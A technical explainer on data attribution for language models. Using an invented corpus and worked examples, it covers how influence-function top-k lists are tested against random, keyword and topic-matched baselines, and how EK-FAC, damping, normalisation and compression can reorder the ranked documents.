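If the true scores at ranks $k$ and $k+1$, ranked by absolute size, differ by more than $2\eta$, the measured list of $k$ is exactly right. The number of candidates has little effect on $\eta$. At $\delta=5\%$, $\eta$ is $4.4\nu/\sqrt{n}$ for the 384 heads of the model studied and would be $5.9\nu/\sqrt{n}$ for a million documents. The gap between scores is harder to satisfy. If a million true scores followed a standard normal distribution, ranks ten and eleven would typically lie about 0.02 apart, and with $\nu=1$ the guarantee would need several hundred thousand measurements. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the guarantee covers the worst case, but there is no particular reason to cut the list at ten unless the scores drop sharply there.

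Training data can have an identifiable effect even when the top score is unremarkable. Grosse and colleagues displayed the score distributions of eight queries, and in none did any sequence raise the log-probability of the completion by as much as 1. They concluded that the model had learned these completions from many sequences together. In the invented example, none of the 40 dated documents stands out individually, but their average measured score is 2 with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.16, which is more than 12 standard errors above zero. A researcher who had picked those 40 by their content, before looking at any scores, would have found the effect.

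## Compare the list with random and topic-matched documents

An unusually high score doesn't show what a document contains, so a researcher can read the listed documents, count those that state the fact, and compare that count with the number expected in a list compiled without the attribution method. The expected number depends on which documents the second list is drawn from.

### Counting the documents that state the fact

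Suppose a second attribution method scores the invented corpus for the Tordesillas query. All of its top ten documents are about the treaty, and five of them give the year 1494. Now take a pool of $M$ documents, $K$ of which state the fact, and draw $k$ documents from it at random. The number $X$ of drawn documents that state the fact follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X=x)=\binom{K}{x}\binom{M-K}{k-x}\Big/\binom{M}{k}$$

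The p-value is the probability that $X$ is at least as large as the number in the list. In the whole corpus, 40 of 1,000,000 documents give the date. A random sample of ten documents includes 0.0004 of these on average, and the probability of five or more is about $2\times10^{-20}$. The same 40 make up a fifth of the 200 documents about the treaty. A random sample of ten from this pool includes two of them on average, and the probability of five or more is 0.029.

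Any method that recognizes the subject will pass the comparison with the whole corpus. Ten documents picked at random from the 200 on the topic typically include two that give the date, which is enough for a p-value of $7\times10^{-8}$ against the whole corpus. Only the comparison within the topic tests whether the method favours documents that give the date.

The list from the opening example fails that test. Seven of its ten documents discuss the treaty, and three of the seven give the date. The p-value against the whole corpus is $7\times10^{-12}$, but seven random documents about the treaty would include three or more with the date 14% of the time.

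Ten documents are a small sample, so a real preference can easily go unnoticed. One remedy is to pool queries. Over twenty similar queries, chance would produce 40 fact-stating documents with a standard deviation of 5.5, so an average of three per list, which is unremarkable for one query, would lie 3.6 standard deviations above chance. A second remedy is to use the scores of all 200 documents to compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random dated document outscores a random undated one. With 40 dated and 160 undated documents, chance gives an AUC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a value above about 0.58 is significant at the 5% level.

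These calculations treat the documents as independent, so the researcher should merge near copies in both the list and the pool before counting. Whoever labels the documents also should not know which ones the method ranked highly.

Automatic labels contain errors. Chang and colleagues used a language model to decide whether a passage supports a fact, and a manual check found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives. Over half of the errors were passages that implied the fact without strictly stating it. In a large pool, even a 1% false positive rate matters, because the classifier would wrongly label about 10,000 of the million invented documents as giving the date, when only 40 do.

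The choice of pool can also reverse the conclusion about a method. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK on factual queries by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first fact-stating sentence, averaged over queries. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences, of which 2.5 on average stated the fact. Random ranking would score roughly 0.04 in the small pool and 0.000002 in the large one, so TRAK beat chance by a factor of ten in the first case and several hundred in the second. But a score of 0.001 means that at most about 1% of queries had a fact-stating sentence in the top ten, so a method can score far above chance and still produce a list that is useless to a reader.

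### Documents that share words or meaning with the query

A keyword search with BM25 provides a stronger baseline than random choice, at little cost. The formula scores a document $d$ for a query $q$ by adding up the words they share:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w} n_q(w)\,\mathrm{IDF}(w)\,\frac{n_d(w)}{n_d(w)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar D\big)}$$

Here $n_q(w)$ and $n_d(w)$ count how often a word $w$ occurs in the query and the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, and $\bar D$ is the average document length. The constant $k_1$ limits how much repeated words raise the score, and $b$ sets the penalty for long documents. The factor $\mathrm{IDF}(w)$ gives rare words more weight. In the invented corpus, "Tordesillas" occurs in 200 documents and has a weight of 8.5. If "signed" occurs in 50,000 documents, its weight is 3.0.

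If BM25 returns the same ten documents as the attribution method, the list may still be right, but it gives no evidence that the method used anything the model had learned. If the lists differ, the documents that only the attribution method returned need an explanation other than shared words.

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, measured how much lists of the most influential documents overlap with lists of the most similar ones. They had six small language models complete 100 prompts, then ranked the same 100,000 web documents by BM25 similarity and by EK-FAC influence. For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11 documents on average, compared with the 0.1 expected if the rankings were unrelated.

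A common topic could explain much of this apparently strong agreement. Two methods that each picked 100 documents at random from the same pool of about 900 would also share about 11 on average. For some queries, the agreement was clearly stronger than chance. For a prompt about a cat's favourite activity, both methods ranked the same document first, and 17 of BM25's top 20 were among the 100 most influential. For other queries, the two rankings had nothing in common.

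The agreement was also lopsided. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were among the 1,000 most influential, while 28% of the 100 most influential were in BM25's top 1,000. Anders and colleagues also tested how well each method could distinguish the other's top 100 from 100 random documents. Influence scores achieved an AUC of 0.83 and BM25 achieved 0.63. Both AUCs pool documents from all queries, so they partly reflect differences in scale between queries.

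The study's result is hard to apply to a list of supporting documents for two reasons. The study ranks documents by absolute influence, so those with strong negative influence appear alongside those with strong positive influence. It also measures influence on both the prompt and the model's response, which may favour documents that repeat the prompt's words.

If a researcher had used BM25 to narrow the 100,000 documents to the top 1,000 before computing influence, the filter would have discarded 72 of the 100 most influential. The resulting list would also look relevant partly because the filter had already removed documents with weaker keyword matches, so the random comparison documents should come from the filtered set too.

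Text embeddings, which turn a passage into a vector that reflects its meaning, can find documents on the query's topic even when their wording differs. Chang and colleagues used an embedding model called Gecko as a baseline alongside BM25. An embedding baseline can show whether a list contains more than documents similar in meaning to the query. BM25 can't show this when a document paraphrases the query.

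### Lists from other queries and from random weights

A document may rank high for the Tordesillas query because it ranks high for every query. To check, one can produce top-ten lists for 100 unrelated queries and count how often each document appears. If the lists were independent random draws from the million documents, the chance that any document would appear on two lists would be at most 50%, and the chance that any would appear on three would be almost zero. If the ferry timetable from the opening example also appears for questions about cookery and football, its high rank for the Tordesillas query is not evidence of a specific connection to the treaty.

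Queries with the same wording but different topics help identify documents that rank highly because they match the query's template rather than its topic. Chang and colleagues found that, even after a standard Hessian correction, many top passages mostly imitated the template of the factual prompts. They reduced the weight of about 1,000 of 65,000 gradient components that were strong across the whole set of queries. In the invented example, lists for other treaties would reveal documents that match the template, as the null queries about invented treaties do.

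A list can also depend only on the text, not on what the model learned. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested for this in classifiers in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. They used each measure to rank the training examples for each test input twice, once with the trained model and once with a model with random weights. A measure passed if the two rankings correlated weakly. All five gradient-based measures passed, including influence functions. Measures that compared only the raw inputs necessarily failed, because they ignore the model.

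Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. Hanawa and colleagues also checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the same class as the test input. The cosine similarity of gradients scored 0.996 on average, and influence functions scored 0.372. In a harder test, they merged the original classes at random into two and trained on the merged labels. To pass, the top example for a cat had to be a cat, rather than any other member of the merged class. Gradient cosine scored 0.753 and influence functions 0.309.

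They recommended gradient cosine on this basis, but more recent results for language models are less favourable. Sindlinger and colleagues compared it with two methods that use a Hessian correction, and it was the weakest of the three for facts and for three of four grammatical patterns.

For a top-k list, the random-weights test should compare the two lists directly rather than correlate the full rankings. Some overlap is likely, because texts that share words tend to produce similar gradients even in a random network. The list from random weights is therefore partly another word-overlap baseline.

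### Documents the model never trained on

Suppose someone writes a new article that gives the treaty's date, then scores the article with the trained model. It may well reach the top ten, although it can't have contributed to the answer. This isn't an error in the score, because the influence function estimates the effect of giving a document slightly more weight in the training objective. The formula is the same for a document from the corpus, which starts with a weight of $1/N$, and a new one, which starts with zero. For the new article, a high score means that adding it to the training data should make the answer more likely.

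Training documents do obey one constraint that new documents escape. At an exact optimum of the average training loss, the gradients of all training documents sum to zero, and so do their influence scores on any query:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}I(z_i,z_q)=\nabla L(z_q,\theta^{*})^{\top}H^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(z_i,\theta^{*})=0$$

Opponents must therefore balance the supporters in the corpus. Large language models are not trained to an exact optimum, so the balance is only approximate for them. Training documents can also score lower than equally informative new ones, because text the model has already learned well has small gradients.

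Documents the model wasn't trained on can help test a claim that particular training documents taught it a fact. One could write 40 articles that give the treaty's date and rank them together with the 40 documents in the corpus that give it. If the new articles rank just as high, the method identifies documents that could have taught the model the date, but doesn't show which ones did.

Newly written articles also allow a closer match than any existing pair of documents, because each article can have two versions that differ only in whether they give the date. If the date made no difference to the score, the dated version would score higher in about half of the 40 pairs, and the chance of it scoring higher in 26 or more would be 4%. Because the model has trained on neither version, familiarity can't distort the comparison.

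Some published evaluations already score documents from outside the training data. Chang and colleagues trained their models on C4, a collection of web text, but one of their main tests used sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The model had never trained on these sentences unless C4 contained copies. They also took a further training step on each retrieved sentence, which likewise tests the effect of adding it. Anders and colleagues used the same 100,000 documents for six models with different training data. Results like these are better evidence of which documents would help a model than of where its answers came from.

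### Corpora with and without the property

One can find out which documents a model needs for an answer by training it with and without them. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for four grammatical patterns and for facts about the world, using GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contained that property. They analysed only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

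Each query came as a pair, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by the influence contrast, which is the score for the correct version $z^{+}$ minus the score for the incorrect version $z^{-}$. For an ordinary influence function this equals

$$\Delta I(z)=\big(\nabla L(z^{+},\theta^{*})-\nabla L(z^{-},\theta^{*})\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^{*})$$

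The words before the two versions diverge contribute the same gradient to both, so their contributions cancel when one version is subtracted from the other. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to length one, so in their case the cancellation is only approximate. For the Tordesillas query, one could subtract the scores for "1506" from those for "1494". A document that only raises the probability of years in general would then lose most of its advantage.

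For the largest model, the share of the top ten sentences containing the grammatical pattern was as follows. K-FAC is EK-FAC without its eigenvalue correction.

| Pattern | Queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *There* with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | below K-FAC |
| Words that need a negation ("not playing anymore") | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | below K-FAC |
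| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | similar to K-FAC |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |

BM25 scores perfectly on reflexives because the two versions of each query differ in the pronoun, so it only has to find sentences with the right one. The filter that defined the pattern also looked for these pronouns. For question word order, the filter was unreliable. In a manual check, 38% of the sentences it selected lacked the pattern, and it missed 38% of those that had it, so the 50.4% for K-FAC is a rough figure.

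For *there* with a quantifier and for question word order, a list for the correct sentence alone was almost as good as the contrast. It was much worse for reflexives and words that need a negation, where most of what makes a sentence influential also makes the incorrect version more likely. In those cases, a top-ten list for the correct sentence would mislead a reader about where the grammar came from.

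Facts were harder, with the best method reaching 35% for the model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. A sentence counted only if it mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France. BM25 scored lower, but the contrast puts it at a disadvantage because subtracting the scores for "Paris is in Germany" from those for "Paris is in France" leaves it with little more than a search for "France". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially, which fits Chang and colleagues' earlier result that it is better at finding passages that state a fact.

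The percentages for facts probably overstate how well a search of the full corpus would do. The researchers combined all the sentences they had removed for a fact with five million others, but the full Wikipedia corpus had about 195 million sentences. The removed sentences were therefore almost 40 times as common in the sample as in the corpus. For the grammatical patterns, the sample kept the original proportions.

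They also examined what else K-FAC ranked in the top ten for the Wikipedia model, this time for facts only:

- 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, for example Paris without France.
- 19% mentioned both.
- 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these also mentioned one of the correct entities, so they overlap with the 66%.
- Between 4% and 9% stated the same relation for a different answer, and between 2% and 13% contained words for the relation but neither entity.

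Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling gradients to unit norm, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Topic-matched documents should therefore also match the listed ones in length. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from document length rather than from the fact.

Each result comes from a single training seed, which matters most for facts. With Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 facts that the full model got right and gained 158 that the full model got wrong. The two models started from the same weights but were trained on their data in a different order. Retraining noise alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so it could account for many of the 261. The researchers suggest instead that the gains come from filtering, since removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, can make the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" when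 asked for another capital. Only more seeds could distinguish these explanations. If noise produced many of the losses, the model did not depend on the removed sentences for those facts, and low precision on them would not count against the attribution methods.

Laura Ruis and colleagues also found in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that influence rankings for larger models often miss documents that state the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues report that documents supporting the fact appeared in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. This is still far above chance. If 40 of the five million ranked documents supported a fact, a random top 500 would include at least one of them about 0.4% of the time.

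### Invented facts and deliberate distractors

It is hard to be sure where a model learned a real fact, so Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on made-up facts. The model could only have learned each fact from the fine-tuning documents containing it. One task introduced functions that always return the same value, and another introduced rules for sorting objects into queues. The researchers varied the number of documents per fact. For the functions, they could also add an equal number of distractors, which copied the format of the queries but described irrelevant functions.

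The score is the share of a fact's $n$ documents that a method places in its top $n$. With 50 invented functions and no distractors, a random ranking would average 2% for any $n$. TRAK fell from about 90% with one document per function to under 10% with 50, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. No other gradient-based method exceeded 35%. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's score to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 32%. BM25 scored well throughout because the function names and the attributes in the rules were distinctive words.

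Some decline is to be expected when more documents teach the same fact, since each of them then matters less. But they should still outrank documents about other functions, which don't matter at all. Yu and colleagues found two reasons why they often did not. The relevant evidence in a document sits in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole text dilutes it. The usual loss also suppresses tokens that the model predicts confidently. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the standard loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

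$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

At $p=0.99$, the factor $1-p$ makes the gradient a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds on the right. The better a model has learned the token that states a fact, the less that token adds to the document's score.

In a test with 50 documents per function and distractors, using the log-odds and only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised recall for the plain product of gradients from 1%, exactly the chance level, to 100%. Each of six methods gained between 35 and 72 percentage points on average over all the tasks. Part of this gain may be specific to the benchmark. In a retraining experiment with real facts, the log-odds still helped, but restricting the score to ten tokens changed little.

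These results make it risky to assume that a document missing from a list had no effect. In the invented corpus, if the model has learned the date thoroughly, all 40 documents containing it could get low scores while less familiar documents about the treaty fill the top ten. The hypergeometric test would then show no preference for documents with the date, although the model learned it from them.

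### Are indirectly relevant documents errors?

Many listed documents seem partly relevant to the fact but don't state it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues found this kind of partial connection in most of the sentences that lacked the target pattern.

There is good reason to regard some of them as real support. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models learned a rare construction, apparently from related ones, after researchers had removed every example of it. In their own Wikipedia experiment, they filtered out the sentences they could find that mentioned both entities, and the model still answered 398 of the facts correctly. The filter may have missed some sentences that used other names. But the model only had to choose from a list of candidate answers,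 and a general expectation about likely answers could often have been enough. Chang and colleagues showed more directly that passages can raise the probability of a fact without stating it.

Indirect learning has limits, however. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study that inserted invented words into the training data and found that models learned from direct examples but failed to generalize from indirect ones. It is also easy to find a plausible connection after the fact. Someone reading ten documents about Spain, ships and treaties could think of a reason why almost any of them might be influential, so the topic-matched documents need to be read the same way.

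Whether an indirect document counts as an error depends on what the list is claimed to show. A biography of Columbus that mentions 1494 several times might make the model more likely to complete any sentence about that period with "1494". If so, it belongs on a list of documents that raised the probability of the answer. But it would have supported the same answer for a treaty signed in 1506, so someone who wants to know where the model learned the date of this treaty should discard it.

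The comparison sets can separate these cases. If the biography also ranks high for other events of the 1490s, or drops in the ranking once the score for a wrong year it also mentions is subtracted, its support for the answer is general. If neither happens, it may contain something specific to the treaty that the reader overlooked. Only retraining without the biography can show whether the answer depends on it.

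## See how EK-FAC and damping can reorder documents

An influence score is the product of a query gradient, an inverse Hessian and a document gradient. For a large language model, we can compute both gradients exactly but not the inverse Hessian, so every published score of this kind uses a substitute for it. Two substitutes can rank the same documents in different orders.

### Why nobody inverts the exact Hessian

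The Hessian of a model with $D$ parameters has $D^2$ entries. For one billion parameters, that is $10^{18}$ entries, or four exabytes at four bytes each. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of $D^3=10^{27}$ operations, which would take a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second about 30,000 years.

The Hessian may have no inverse, in which case more hardware would not help. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature of the training loss along one direction in parameter space, and inverting the Hessian means dividing by each eigenvalue. A partly trained network usually has some eigenvalues that are zero or negative. If any eigenvalue is zero, the inverse does not exist. A negative eigenvalue flips the sign of that direction's contribution to a document's influence score, so support is counted as opposition.

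The score only needs the product of the inverse and the query gradient $v$, which an iterative method can approximate without ever storing the matrix. Koh and Liang used one called LiSSA, which repeats the step

$$r_j=v+\big(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\big)r_{j-1}$$

Here $\tilde G$ is the curvature estimated on a small random batch of training data, $\lambda$ is the damping and $\alpha$ is a step size. The product $\alpha r_j$ approaches the damped inverse times $v$. Each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and Grosse and colleagues note that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, which it must repeat for every query. EK-FAC avoids this by approximating the curvature matrix with one that is easy to invert, so most of the computation happens once per model.

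### Building EK-FAC

The construction begins by splitting the Hessian into two parts. Let $u_n(\theta)$ be the network's outputs on training example $n$. In a language model, these are the scores for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Differentiating the average loss twice gives

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n J_n^{\top}H_n^{(u)}J_n}_{G}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n\sum_k g_{nk}\nabla^2u_{nk}}_{R}$$

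$J_n$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. $H_n^{(u)}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $g_{nk}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output $k$. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ includes the curvature of the loss but omits $R$, the curvature of the network. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G+\lambda I$ is invertible for every positive $\lambda$.

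This step is exact if the outputs depend linearly on the parameters, or if the model predicts every training example perfectly, so that all the slopes $g_{nk}$ are zero. A language model can't meet the second condition because text isn't fully predictable. Reaching a minimum of the training loss isn't enough, because the gradients there only average to zero across examples. Hong and colleagues note that the step is also exact within each layer if the activations are piecewise linear, such as ReLU, because $R$ then only affects pairs of different layers.

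There is more than one Gauss-Newton matrix, and software may instead use a cruder approximation called the empirical Fisher matrix. For a language model, $G$ equals the average product of a gradient with itself when the labels come from the model's own predictions. The empirical Fisher uses the actual training labels. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, show that it matches the Hessian only under a stricter condition, that the exponential of the negative loss is linear in the parameters. In the earlier one-parameter fit to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the gradients at the best fit are 3, 2, 1 and −6, so the empirical Fisher value is 12.5, while the Hessian is 1. This difference only rescales all the scores when there is one parameter, but with many parameters each direction gets a different factor, so documents can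 change places in the ranking.

$G$ is still far too large, so the next step keeps one block for each layer and sets everything else to zero:

$$G\approx\operatorname{diag}(G_1,\dots,G_L)$$

The discarded blocks measure how similarly changes to two different layers affect the model's outputs, and the step is exact if these blocks are zero. Hong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the blocks between layers shrink relative to those within layers as the number of output classes grows. This would make the step more accurate for language models, which have large vocabularies. But the result covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, both at random initialisation, so it is weak evidence about a trained network with dozens of layers.

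Even one layer's block is too large to invert. Consider a layer that multiplies an input vector $a$ of length $M$ by a weight matrix to give $P$ outputs, and let $b$ be the gradient with respect to those outputs. On a single token, the gradient for the weights is the Kronecker product $a\otimes b$, which multiplies every entry of $a$ by the whole of $b$. K-FAC, or Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, averages the two parts separately:

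$$G_\ell=\mathbb E\big[aa^{\top}\otimes bb^{\top}\big]\approx\mathbb E\big[aa^{\top}\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[bb^{\top}\big]=A\otimes S$$

For $M=4{,}096$ and $P=16{,}384$, the full block has $4.5\times10^{15}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 285 million. Inverting them separately is enough, because $(A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$.

K-FAC treats inputs and gradients on the same token as independent. Suppose an input is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient of one output is 1 on exactly the same tokens and 0 elsewhere. The true curvature for the weight between them is 0.01. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input by the average squared gradient, each 0.01, and gets 0.0001, so without damping its inverse amplifies that weight's gradient a hundred times too much. The approximation is exact if inputs and gradients really are independent. According to Mlodozeniec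 and colleagues, it is also exact for a single data point and for deep linear networks with squared loss.

Transformers apply the same weights at every token, so a document's gradient is a sum over its tokens. Grosse and colleagues compare two extremes for a sequence of $T$ tokens. If the tokens' gradients are independent, the curvature is $T$ times that of one token, and if they are identical, it is $T^2$ times as large. For their 512-token sequences, these extremes differ by a factor of 512. They expect directions for grammar to be closer to the first case and directions for a text's overall topic to show long-range correlations. If so, a K-FAC fit that treats tokens as independent would underestimate the curvature of topic directions and amplify them too much. Documents could then rise in the ranking just because they share the query's topic.

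EK-FAC corrects some of these errors. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, and let $Q=Q_A\otimes Q_S$. K-FAC takes the curvature along each column of $Q$ to be a product of one eigenvalue of $A$ and one of $S$. EK-FAC measures it instead, using gradients $g$ summed over all tokens of a sequence:

$$\Lambda_{kk}=\mathbb E\big[(Q^{\top}g)_k^2\big],\qquad G_\ell\approx Q\Lambda Q^{\top}$$

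In the example with the rarely active input, this correction replaces 0.0001 with the correct 0.01 if the weight lies along one of the columns of $Q$. The correction rescales the directions in $Q$ but cannot rotate them, so it is exact only if those directions are also the eigenvectors of the true block. Otherwise, it gives each direction the right curvature but still omits the interactions between directions.

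EK-FAC also needs memory for $Q_A$, $Q_S$ and $\Lambda$, which together hold $M/P+P/M+1$ times as many numbers as the layer has weights, or 5.25 times as many for the layer above. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting each layer into smaller blocks, which discards further interactions.

Damping then only has to be added to the measured eigenvalues:

$$(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}v\approx Q(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}Q^{\top}v$$

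Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ in each layer to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue.

### Two documents that change places

A model with two parameters, one in each of two layers, is small enough to work out by hand. Take two documents from the invented corpus. Document A discusses the Treaty of Tordesillas without giving its date, and document B gives the date. The Hessian, the query gradient and the document gradients are

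$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\quad q=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad g_A=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad g_B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is $1-0.81=0.19$, so

$$H^{-1}q=\frac1{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.89\\-2.11\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by the document gradients gives A a score of 0.79 and B a score of 2.89. The parameters belong to different layers, so a layer-by-layer approximation replaces both values of 0.9 with zero. The Hessian becomes the identity matrix, and A, the document without the date, now ranks above B, with a score of 1.5 against 1.0.

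Damping can also reverse the order even when the full matrix is available. With $\lambda$ added to the diagonal, A ranks above B when $0.5(1+\lambda) > 0.9$, or $\lambda > 0.8$.

| Matrix | Damping | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0.79 | 2.89 |
| Full | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.63 |
| Full | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Full | 1 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Separate layers | 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Separate layers | 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.91 |

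The average eigenvalue here is 1, so the rule from Grosse and colleagues would set the damping to 0.1. At that value, B ranks above A when the full matrix is used. Dropping the cross-layer term puts A first, and no amount of damping restores the correct order.

The same matrix can arise inside a single layer, where EK-FAC keeps a block for all the parameters. Suppose the layer has two inputs and one output. Half the tokens have inputs (1, 1) and a squared output gradient of 1.9, and the other half have inputs (1, −1) and a squared gradient of 0.1. The true block is then the matrix $H$ above. K-FAC averages the outer products of the inputs separately from the squared gradients. The first average is the identity matrix and the second is 1, so K-FAC's approximation is also the identity. Any two perpendicular axes are eigenvectors of the identity, and standard software returns the coordinate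 axes. The curvature along each of these is 1, so the eigenvalue correction changes nothing and A stays ahead.

### Flat directions carry the most weight and the most error

The eigenvectors of $H$ explain the reversal. Along the direction (1, 1), in which both parameters rise together, the loss is steep and the eigenvalue is 1.9. Along (1, −1) it is nearly flat, with an eigenvalue of 0.1. Document A's gradient lies entirely in the steep direction, while B's has equal parts in both. With damping $\lambda$, the scores are

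$$I(A)=\frac{1.5}{1.9+\lambda},\qquad I(B)=\frac{0.75}{1.9+\lambda}+\frac{0.25}{0.1+\lambda}$$

Without damping, the flat direction provides 2.5 of B's 2.89 points, even though it accounts for only a tenth of the query gradient's squared length, because the inverse multiplies the flat component by 10 and the steep one by about 0.5. This weighting is useful because moving the parameters in a flat direction has little effect on the loss on the rest of the training data. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

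The weighting also magnifies errors. If an approximation underestimates both eigenvalues by 0.05, B's contribution rises from 0.395 to 0.405 in the steep direction but doubles from 2.5 to 5 in the flat direction. Damping of 0.1 limits the flat direction's rise to a third, from 1.25 to 1.67, but it also halves the contribution before any error, from 2.5 to 1.25. Damping therefore makes the score more stable but reduces some of its most informative part.

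In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how much flat directions matter by computing influence scores for image classifiers using only directions with eigenvalues above a threshold. They varied the threshold from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Leaving out the flatter directions made the scores much worse at predicting the outputs of retrained models.

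They also showed that stopping an iterative method early has a similar effect to extra damping. After $J$ terms with step size $\alpha$, the approximate result is

$$\big(G+(\lambda+\tfrac{1}{\alpha J})I\big)^{-1}v$$

In the two-document example with no explicit damping and a step size of 0.5, B overtakes A at the fourth term. The flat direction needs about 60 terms to reach 95% of its full contribution. Stopping the solver early therefore applies damping even when $\lambda$ is set to zero.

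Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and refines it iteratively, using the full Gauss-Newton matrix, including the terms between layers. In their experiments this took a few hundred extra iterations per query. If ASTRA were applied to the example with a small damping value, it would start with A ahead and finish with B ahead.

Some pairs of documents can't change places, because if their gradients point in exactly the same direction, changing the inverse multiplies both scores by the same factor. Near copies therefore tend to move up or down together. Among documents with different gradients, those around the cut-off are the most likely to change places because their scores are closest. With the power-law tail of index 3 used earlier, the top score is typically about 26% above the second, but the tenth is only 3% above the eleventh. An error of 5% could easily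 change which document comes tenth while leaving the first in place. If the million scores instead followed a normal distribution, about 50 documents outside the list would be within 10% of the tenth score. Documents with very different scores can also change places. B's exact score is more than three times A's, but the layer-by-layer approximation reverses their order.

### Compression, normalisation and the choice of layers

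A gradient has one component for each model parameter, so researchers usually compress gradients, which can remove flat directions entirely. Keeping only the steepest direction in the two-document example would give A a score of 0.79 and B a score of 0.39. Random projection treats all directions alike but adds noise. If gradients are projected to 65,000 numbers, about the size TrackStar uses, the cosine between two unrelated gradients has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.004. Among a million unrelated documents, the largest such error would be about 0.02, enough to reorder documents with nearly equal scores.

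Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients instead. After multiplying each layer's gradient matrix by the inverse curvature, they replaced it with a rank-32 approximation, which let them hold hundreds of queries in memory. The compressed and uncompressed scores correlated almost perfectly for the queries they checked. This may not hold for other models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that for diffusion models, which generate images, storing each number at lower precision worked much better than a low-rank approximation. They suggest that gradients in these models aren't close to low rank.

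Scaling document gradients to length one also changes the ranking. A's gradient has length 1.41 and B's has length 1, so scaling lowers A's score by almost 30% and leaves B's unchanged. With the full matrix, the damping at which A overtakes B rises from 0.8 to 7.3. The scores also depend on whether one scales before or after correcting for curvature. Without damping, B's score is 5.2 times A's if one divides by the length of the raw gradient, but only 1.6 times if one divides by the length of the corrected gradient, as TrackStar does.

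A related choice is whether to sum or average the loss over a document's tokens. Averaging divides each document's score by its length, which favours short documents. Grosse and colleagues used the sum because their way of estimating $G$ requires it. All their sequences had 512 tokens, so the choice could not affect their ranking through length, but it could in a corpus where lengths vary.

Finally, many implementations score only some of the layers. When the curvature has separate blocks, the total score is a sum of layer scores:

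$$I(z_m,z_q)=\sum_{\ell}\nabla_\ell L(z_q)^{\top}(G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1}\nabla_\ell L(z_m)$$

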